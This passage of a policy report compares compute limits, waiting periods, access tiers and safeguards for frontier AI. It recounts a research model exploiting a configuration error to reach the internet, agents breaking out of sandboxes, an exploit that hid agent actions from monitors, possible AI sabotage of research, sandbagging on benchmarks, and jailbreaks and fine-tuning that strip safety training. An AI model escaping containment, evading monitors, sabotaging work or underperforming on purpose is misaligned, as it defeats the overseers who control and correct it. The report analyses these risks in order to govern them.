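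A national limit does not bind developers in other countries, who could catch up while it is in force. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates the current American lead at four to eight months, but expects China to take longer than that to catch up during a halt, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms. It adds that American companies are poorly protected against theft by governments, so if they race ahead, China could steal the most capable models soon after they are built. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead at the level of capability where a lead matters. This depends on security improving during the delay, which a compute limit would not ensure.

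International limits create a different danger if they collapse. Under a long agreement, companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, so they would have far more when it ended. A company that had been using 5 per cent of its compute for capability research could go to 60 per cent almost overnight, and apply everything it had learned in the meantime. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to protect agreements between countries against this. Scher and colleagues considered closing down existing chips and factories, which could mean that a country that broke the agreement needed a decade or more to rebuild, but judged that allowing chips for current AI was a better balance of cost and safety.

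## Delaying the use of new models in AI research

A waiting period requires a developer's researchers to keep using older models for a set time after the developer finishes training a new one. It targets only the loop in which each model helps to build the next, whereas a compute limit restricts the developer's experiments whether people or AI agents design them. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because it would keep the loop from running out of control. It would also give people time to study a new model before it influenced its successors.

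### Fourteen days, 90 days and nine months

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before a new model can be used in AI research. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the wait as an experimental measure for newly trained models that advance the frontier. The same day, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, listed speed limits on recursive self-improvement among his principles for American legislation. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this and his company's 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. The AI Futures Project would allow only AIs trained at least nine months earlier to do AI research.

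| | Anthropic's rule | Amodei's proposed law | AI Futures Project's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 14 days | 60 to 90 days | Perhaps nine months |
| Models covered | Anthropic's new models, if they advance the frontier | Frontier models | All AI models |
| Barred use | Research to make future models more capable | Making future frontier models more capable | Conducting or assisting AI research |
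| Exempt | Safety work | Work that does not make future frontier models more capable | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring, but nothing if exemptions prove too complex or too easy to abuse |
| Who could lengthen the wait | Anthropic | A qualified agency | The government |

Fist and Khan, writing for the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, observe that AI companies now seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before the public gets them. The nine-month rule would probably also reverse this order, so that a company would usually sell a model to customers well before its own researchers could use it to build the next one.

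### How much a wait slows research

If a developer finishes a model every 120 days and would otherwise use it in research immediately, a 14-day delay takes up about 12 per cent of that cycle, a 60-day delay half, and a 90-day delay 75 per cent. A nine-month delay, about 270 days, lasts two and a quarter cycles, so the researchers would always be using a model two or three generations old.

The slowdown is smaller than those percentages, because the older models keep working during the wait. If each new model makes research g times as fast as the last one did, a wait of w days (up to a full cycle) costs

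share of research lost = (w ÷ 120) × (1 − 1 ÷ g)

If g is 1.5, a 90-day wait causes a loss of 0.75 × 0.33, or 25 per cent. The table gives the loss for other values, assuming that new models still arrive every 120 days. The last column accounts for researchers being two or three generations behind.

| Speed-up from each new model | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
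| 1.2 times | 2% | 8% | 13% | 33% |
| 1.5 times | 4% | 17% | 25% | 59% |
| 3 times | 8% | 33% | 50% | 91% |

The top row is probably closest to the present. METR's estimates imply that AI had raised Anthropic's research pace by a factor of about 1.8 by October 2026. If three generations of models contributed equally, each multiplied the pace by about 1.2. At that rate, Anthropic's 14-day delay sets its research back by about a week a year, and a law requiring a 90-day delay would set it back by about six and a half weeks. These figures are a little high, because a careful developer would spend some time testing a new model before giving it to staff even if no delay were required.

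Work seems to move to other models when a company restricts its best one, judging by OpenAI's records. On 7 August 2026, after evidence that Astra might have critical hacking skills, OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent. This compute was for training and experimenting on Astra, not for work that Astra did as a researcher, so the figures are only indirect evidence about waiting periods.

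The table's bottom row shows why a wait has more effect the faster AI improves itself. Losing a new model for 90 days hardly matters if it is barely better at research than the old one, but the same wait halves the year's research if the new model is three times as fast. Fist and Khan cannot rule out a future in which jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking arrive every week or every day. In an extreme case, only the newest model could design a better one, and it would need ten days to do so. With no wait, the developer would get through about 36 generations a year. With a wait, each generation would last at least as long as the wait, however fast the AI became. A 14-day wait would cut the number of generations to 15 a year, a 90-day wait to fewer than four, and a nine-month wait to about one.

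The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage over fixed shares of compute, which would slow progress more at lower levels of capability and less at higher ones. The nine-month rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research it does or train the next model to serve its own goals. But because the rule is based on a model's age, a company could still use a ten-month-old model that it had caught trying to sabotage research.

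### Deciding which models and which work to cover

Training rarely has a clear end, since developers continue post-training a model for months. If every update restarted the delay, a minor fix could keep a model out of research for another nine months. If no update did, a developer could heavily improve an old base model and use the result immediately. That would be a large loophole, since OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025 came largely from post-training. A regulator could restart the delay only when an update uses more than a set amount of compute, though some kinds of post-training improve a model a lot with little compute.

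Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, which excludes trivial updates but requires someone to judge whether a model qualifies. A company that trails its rivals could train a model that greatly speeds up its own research without advancing the frontier, and the rule would not cover it. Benchmark scores could settle clear cases, but near a threshold, wide margins of error and models that underperform on purpose would again be a problem. The AI Futures Project also considered barring any model above a set score on Epoch AI's capability index from AI research. It calls this version more complicated and thinks one country could hold the limit constant only if it set the limit fairly high. The nine-month rule relies on a date, which is much easier to check than a capability, but read literally it would also ban a small, harmless program trained last month to sort research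 data.

The next difficulty is deciding what counts as AI research. OpenAI has sorted its own agents' output using Epoch AI's scheme, which divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A similar classifier could flag most of what a waiting period should cover, but some cases would still be hard to classify. For example, an agent that repairs a broken data centre helps with AI research if the data centre trains models and helps customers if it runs models for them, and data centres often do both.

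An exemption for safety research raises the same problem as a reserved share of compute, because a company eager to use its new model could describe capability work as safety work. One option the AI Futures Project suggests is again to require publication, by allowing safety research with the newest models only within the share of compute whose results the company has to publish. Fist and Khan want to limit only the riskiest activities. They list possible criteria for choosing them, such as the speed of the research or the kind of capability it aims at, but do not settle on any.

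Auditors would then have to check the logs. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible "with some iteration" if auditors have access like that of a privileged employee. AI could do much of the reading, and the group points out that auditors can wipe an AI's memory afterwards, which protects trade secrets better than using a human auditor. Large, sustained use of a forbidden model would be hard to hide, but a short conversation would be much easier to miss and may be enough to give a researcher an important idea. One OpenAI researcher credited conversations with a coding agent for key insights into GPT-6.2 Astra. A researcher could also ask a rival company's new model from a personal account, which Anthropic's rule would not forbid because it covers only Anthropic's own models.

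Auditors may also be allowed to see too little. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for giving evaluators access, but complains that neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. Auditing a waiting period depends more on this access than auditing a compute cap does, because the auditor has to see what a model did, not just how many chips it used.

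### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back work on their strongest models this year, which gives some idea of how a delay affects a company and how the company can use it. After its agents attacked outside targets in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It described "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Its new monitoring system also permanently adds compute use equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored activity uses.

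In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also stopped running frontier models internally, so the halt was close to an 11-day waiting period.

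OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other organisations' systems. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure, and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

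Eleven days was therefore long enough to find and repair serious weaknesses, at least for a company that knew what it was looking for, but it remained unclear whether the repairs were sufficient. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

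Anthropic has delayed a different stage. It had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but has put this off until January, a wait of six weeks or more. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company's filing for a stock market listing gave the reason as protecting model weights and other intellectual property from theft. Amodei's November essay added alignment as a reason, and he said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he will extend it if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January.

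Anthropic put most of the effort into staffing and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved dozens of technical employees from teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to safety and security projects, and is now moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and began replacing outside software with its own.

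Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays", and the filing warned investors that pauses could hold back revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. But Anthropic's researchers kept working. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report, cites a footnote in which Amodei expects smaller-scale work to win back some of the lost time, though not most of it. Better methods found during the six weeks can go straight into the postponed run. A waiting period on using new models in AI research slows the research itself, so it leaves less room to catch up afterward.

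A critic quoted in Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. The filing is some evidence against this, because it disclosed the delay a month before the essay and described it as a business risk, but nobody outside the company can rule out the accusation.

### Whether waiting is worth it

The most common objection is that a delay would help rivals. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. At today's speed-up, a 90-day wait would set American labs back by about six and a half weeks a year, not the full 90 days, and a law would apply to all of them equally. If each new model made research three times as fast, however, they would lose half a year of progress every year. A Chinese developer with equally good models and no such rule could then close the gap quickly. So the rule would slow a runaway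 loop most when a country that obeyed it alone would lose the most ground.

The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to pull ahead. It expects Chinese developers to slow down too, as they would under a compute limit. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says. Both replies are stronger arguments for a temporary national rule than for a permanent one.

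According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but never explained who would control the officials with the power to shut it down. An agency that could extend a wait indefinitely would have great power over a company whose research depended on its newest model. Congress could limit that power by capping the number of extensions and requiring the agency to publish its reasons.

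Other critics think 14 days is too short. Amodei answers that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. Still, METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so a 14-day wait leaves time for a round of tests but very little time to act on a bad result. The delay is more useful as practice in deciding which work the rule covers, before a longer wait makes mistakes more serious.

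Some people doubt that the danger is real. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train", and notes that some readers see Anthropic's warnings as business strategy. Fist and Khan take the risk seriously but list reasons why automation might not speed progress up much. Research could run short of compute or data, extra effort could yield less and less, and skill at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. In August, Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests of its Mythos models did. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which weakens the sceptical view, but the finding covers only one company.

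The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement will accept a waiting period because, on their view, it would change little. If each new model speeds research up by only 5 per cent, a 90-day wait reduces a year's progress by less than 4 per cent. The auditing would take the same amount of work however little the wait slows research, since someone still has to sort the research logs.

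## Limiting who can use a model

A waiting period restricts only the developer's own researchers. Access limits apply to everyone else, and set who may use a finished model and on what terms. They reduce how widely a model can be used without changing its capability.

The idea grew out of a debate about how developers should release models. In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer offers a model through an interface it controls, so it can enforce rules, monitor how people use the model and end their access. In 2023 Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, in which a developer gives up control as it moves toward openness. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues then recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models and suggested staged release and gated access instead.

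### From a few staff to anyone with a hard drive

| Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can see | What it can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some staff | A frontier model that Anthropic kept from full internal use in 2026 | Every session, on its own machines | Everything, at once |
| All staff | The best models at most AI companies, for weeks or months before release | Every session, but far more of them | Everything, at some cost to its own research |
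| Vetted partners | Claude Mythos 5 | Use by organisations it has checked | The model, its safeguards and each partner's access |
| Identified customers | A service that requires registration and proof of identity | Use by people it can name | The same, person by person |
| Anyone who pays | Claude Fable 5 | Use by each account, without always knowing who is behind it | The same, though a banned user may open a new account |
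| Anyone with the weights | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Nothing about private use | Nothing in copies that people already have |

Some models are never released beyond the first two steps. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). Outside evaluators need nearly as much access as staff, so they don't fit neatly on the ladder. Toh and Jain treat them as a separate class that should have access to any system above the most basic tier.

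The last step, publishing the weights, differs from the others because the developer cannot reverse it. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes and fit on one portable drive. Once people have copied them, the developer can take down the download page or publish a safer version, but they can keep using the copies they have. Holding those weights in memory takes at least ten H100 chips, so few people could run the model at home, but a small company could rent the chips for an afternoon.

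People who have a copy of a model's weights can also remove its safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of compute. In another, training on about a hundred examples was enough. Researchers have also removed the protections of GPT-4, a closed model, through the service that lets customers fine-tune it, but the provider of a closed model can notice the attempt and close the account. A safety test of a published model therefore reveals little about the versions other people will make from it. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, except that the developer may not know it has happened.

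### How a tier is assigned

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model has three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously and whose weights are open to all. "AI for Exploration" is for research and business, and adds registration, proof of identity and recorded use as capability rises. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is for vetted organisations only, and its weights stay private.

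The assessment is mostly about the system. For capability, an assessor would look at training compute, benchmark scores and tests of dangerous abilities, and rely mainly on the last of these near the frontier. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. The assessor also considers the field of use, the declared purpose and the safety record, including whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to train them away. The strictest of the four ratings sets the tier:

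T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_field, T_purpose and safety)

The imaginary furniture importer's invoice agent shows how strict this can be. An ordinary mid-range model might rate 2 for capability and 2 for field. Because the agent pays bills without asking, it rates 3 for autonomy, and Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in at least tier 3. The highest of these numbers sets the tier, max(2, 3, 2, 3) = 3, so the importer would need vetting of the kind meant for defence and aviation. The same model in a chat window would be in tier 2, where its weights might be public, and anyone who downloaded them could then connect it to a bank account. Autonomy depends largely on how a model is deployed, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to publish weights.

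The scheme is less specific about users. At the top tier, access depends on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but Toh and Jain give no test for any of them. Under their formula for how widely a system may spread, access narrows as capability, autonomy or stakes rise, but the formula doesn't set by how much. They don't report testing the scheme. They propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers under published criteria. In 2026, developers and the US government made these assignments between them, one model at a time.

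### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched two versions of a successor. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but filters sent most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the hacking filters lifted, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Both cost the same. Anthropic kept records of all traffic on both for 30 days to investigate misuse, and promised not to train on them.

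According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government sent the company a letter three days later, on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic employees who are foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of American export-control powers of this kind.

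Anthropic cut off Americans even though the order did not require it, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. A provider whose service is open to anyone who pays can narrow access quickly only if it already knows who its customers are.

Anthropic's first account of the cause, on 12 June, described a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards that had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that researchers at Amazon had found the method and that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several other models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these results are right, the government recalled a model over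 something that weaker models could already do. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it says the letter gave no specific reasons.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported method, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Business Standard reports that the controls were lifted only on Fable 5. Anthropic says they ended for both models, and that access to Mythos 5 stayed limited because the company was still agreeing with the government which other partners could have it. Access still differed on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 went on general sale and Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*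 (2026).

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to around 20 companies.

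Accounts differ on who chose the trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI only informed the government. But Quartz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is more specific, but both accounts can be true if OpenAI proposed names and officials approved them. Fortune notes that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but OpenAI knew that officials had forced a rival's best models offline two weeks earlier.

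OpenAI had judged that Sol, the strongest version, did not cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The company still accepted the limit on access, but said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI set general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

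The limit also covered Luna, the version designed for speed and low cost. Limiting all three versions had some justification, since OpenAI's tests showed that each got much better at hacking when it had more time to reason. A scheme like Toh and Jain's would still have rated each version separately, and might have allowed the weakest to come out first.

### Anthropic's hold in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed three delays, which press accounts have tended to conflate. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", as Johnson quotes him, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Finally, it had delayed the start of pretraining for the next model by at least six weeks, a delay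 that Johnson's article attaches to the release instead. The pause on release has no stated length and ends when Anthropic decides that its classifiers are good enough.

None of this took away a model that customers already had. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the training delay left the current range untouched, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that the products selling this quarter arrived on schedule and that nobody outside the company saw the original calendar. That is a fair complaint about the training delay. Outsiders can check a hold on release a little more easily, because they can see that no stronger model has gone on sale, but they cannot tell whether safety is the reason.

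### Who was kept out

The clearest evidence that limiting access to a model can set back its developer comes from Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held the model back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. According to Tech Trenches, which dates the hold from February to June, Amodei thought this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

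It is much harder to say whether this kept out attackers. A company that applies under its own name is easy to turn away, but a criminal would steal the login of someone already admitted. Claw Times, a minor site that quotes OpenAI, says that since 1 June individuals using the company's most permissive hacking models have had to use a login method that resists phishing. That closes one common route, but it doesn't stop an insider at an approved firm or show how many accounts thieves had used before.

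Distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities without stealing the model, by buying its answers and training on them. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude for the benefit of developers in authoritarian countries. Requests to Fable 5 that look like distillation go to Opus 4.8 instead, so a copier who is caught still gets answers from a strong model. Anthropic's launch post doesn't give the number of attempts the company catches.

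Copiers are probably difficult to catch because they can spread their work over many accounts. Fable 5 costs $50 per million tokens of output, so a billion tokens, roughly ten thousand books, would cost $50,000 plus the cost of the questions, which is little for a company that trains models. If the copier used 1,000 accounts, each would spend about $50 on output and look like an ordinary customer. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, the public version exposes most of what makes the restricted one valuable. The filters protect hacking skill better by blocking answers that would reveal it, but they don't protect general programming ability, which is part of what hacking requires.

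### How long the restriction lasts

An access limit is only useful until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In Anthropic's tests in June, Kimi K2.7 reproduced everything in the Amazon report. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic's point was that ordinary models could do everything in the report. The result does not show that Kimi K2.7 had caught up with Mythos, because the comparison did not cover the hardest attacks that Mythos can carry out.

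Estimates put the American lead over Chinese models at four to 12 months, which is roughly how long limiting access to an American model could matter. If those estimates apply to hacking, and a Chinese developer publishes its weights as soon as it catches up, holding a model back for four months uses up between a third and all of that time. Either assumption could be wrong. Business Standard reports that China's commerce ministry has met technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models, and that legal scholars there have discussed a law that could confine frontier systems to domestic release. If Beijing imposed such restrictions, American access limits would stay useful for longer.

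Limiting access gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tools. Claw Times reports that Mythos Preview can find thousands of previously unknown flaws on its own. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, everybody who installs the update benefits, including people who never get access to the model. This is the strongest argument for a vetted tier, but it holds only if partners fix shared software as well as their own systems.

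### What defenders and researchers lost

During the June shutdown, Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, US organisations for two weeks and foreign partners for longer. The loss may have been modest for some partners, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Any partner still running Mythos Preview could have kept using it, and Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as comparable to that older model or somewhat stronger.

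Ordinary customers had fewer alternatives. A software project by a reviewer at ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, halted because the older Opus models were much less accurate at it. De Mooy thinks the lasting damage is to trust, because universities, health systems and banks learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a supplier they relied on.

AI researchers faced a different restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes Anthropic's policy of limiting the model's usefulness for AI research without telling the people affected. Anthropic dropped the policy on 10 June, a day after launch, when researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Secrecy made the restriction worse than a refusal, because a researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may publish a false finding about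 what the model can do. Anthropic does tell users when Fable 5 passes a request to Opus 4.8, so biologists know that they are getting the weaker model for most of their questions. Only a small number of them can join the programme that removes the filters.

### Power for those admitted

Roughly 100 organisations had approved access in early August, but nobody had published the criteria for joining them. De Mooy calls this "industrial policy without accountability" and expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate access. An admitted bank could find the weaknesses in its systems months before its smaller competitors could find theirs, and could write software faster in the meantime.

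Foreign customers have another reason for suspicion. Business Standard observes that many past trade restrictions justified by security were really protectionism. It also raises the possibility that the June order was partly an attempt to pressure Anthropic by an administration that disliked the company for trying to put ethical limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. The quick end to the controls is consistent with that reading, but also with Anthropic's explanation that it satisfied the government with a better filter.

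Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier access "concentrates capability in fewer hands", but argue that a broad middle tier, together with real access for vetted researchers and auditors at the top, would reduce the problem without removing it. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos puts the broad middle tier into practice. The company found that no filter intervened in more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Most customers gave up little, and the partners' advantage was largely confined to hacking, where the scheme is meant to give defenders an advantage.

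The reply is much weaker when the whole model is withheld, as with GPT-5.6, because the 20 companies with access had a better tool for every kind of work. That is tolerable for thirteen days, but a year of it could determine which firms survive in some industries. Neither the government nor OpenAI had set a maximum length when the preview began.

Limiting access does the least to prevent concentration of power when a developer withholds its best model from the public but lets its own staff use it. Their use may matter most, because they can apply the model to building the next one. Withholding a model in this way reduces its reach but increases the developer's advantage. In November, Anthropic limited its employees' use of one model and paused sales of others, but it decides for itself when to lift the internal limit. A rule meant to prevent concentration would have to restrict the developer's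 staff as strictly as its customers.

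## Limiting what a deployed system can do

A customer who passes vetting may still ask for something dangerous, and an agent working for an honest customer may be deceived by a forged invoice. Developers and customers therefore also limit the system itself, starting with what the model knows.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

Developers can start limiting a model before pretraining by removing dangerous material from the data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restore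 those it judged harmless. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute used in training.

The team measured the result with questions on background biology, a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that took part in the study, published the scores below on *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for one of the models.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter | Unfiltered model, knowledge suppressed after training |
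|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, each answer scored separately (chance is 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Biology, all four options visible (chance is 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 27.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 42.7% |

The last column shows circuit breaking, a form of unlearning, which means removing or suppressing knowledge in a finished model. Circuit breaking retrains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when the topic comes up. It did as well as filtering or better on these tests.

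The team trained the models further, as anyone with a copy of the weights could. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing biology. The team then trained the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the study.

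*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that ten thousand steps of training takes only about 10 hours and $50 on a single Nvidia H200 chip, and puts the price of reversing the filter at under $100. Complete recovery would probably cost somewhat more, since the filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the run. The attacker would also need a suitable collection of papers and the skill to train a model.

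Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, experimented on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model (3 billion parameters), this cost $47 to $79 and, by the usual formula, took less than 0.5 per cent of the compute used in pretraining.

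Filtering training data works better when it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with a slight loss in biology and none in unrelated subjects. Undoing the filter took up to 13 times as many training tokens as undoing an established unlearning method. The models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

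A filtered model can also use information it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. An agent with a search tool could therefore recover much of what the filter took out, if the material is online. A developer that hosts its own model could use this to its advantage by connecting the model to a library of sensitive biology only for vetted scientists.

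Filtering training data suits knowledge found in a recognisable set of documents. Hacking skills are harder to remove this way because much of hacking is ordinary programming, and a model trained without programming would be of little use to most customers.

### Filtering requests and answers

A developer that hosts a model can block particular uses without removing the model's knowledge. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to recognise a type of content, read each request and check the answer as the model writes it. If a classifier detects something forbidden, the system stops the response or passes the request to a weaker model. This protection works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

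*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system of classifiers that protected one of the company's models against questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model with classifiers blocked 95 per cent of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

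A classifier that blocks 95 per cent of attempts gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding, 14 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can close an account after the first few, so the classifier protects much better when someone acts on its alarms.

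*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sharply reduces the computation needed for screening. A lightweight check screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges on real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a single method that got full answers to all eight forbidden test questions. An earlier version had passed the same test, but specialists working outside the paid testing programme later broke it with substantial effort and automated tools.

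Even if the classifier flags only 0.05 per cent of exchanges, most of the people it stops are innocent. Out of a million exchanges, it flags 500. If ten of the million were dangerous and it caught them all, the other 490 flags would be false alarms. Accepting so many false alarms can still be worthwhile when one miss could help somebody build a weapon, but it rules out treating every flag as evidence of bad intent.

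Claude Fable 5 shows how many more harmless requests are blocked when a developer is unsure of its classifier. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In more than 99 per cent of cases, the filter it added after the June shutdown stops the method Amazon had reported, but it also flags more routine coding. The biology filters caught almost every biology question at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut interventions by about 85 per cent in August, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic concedes that professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for research.

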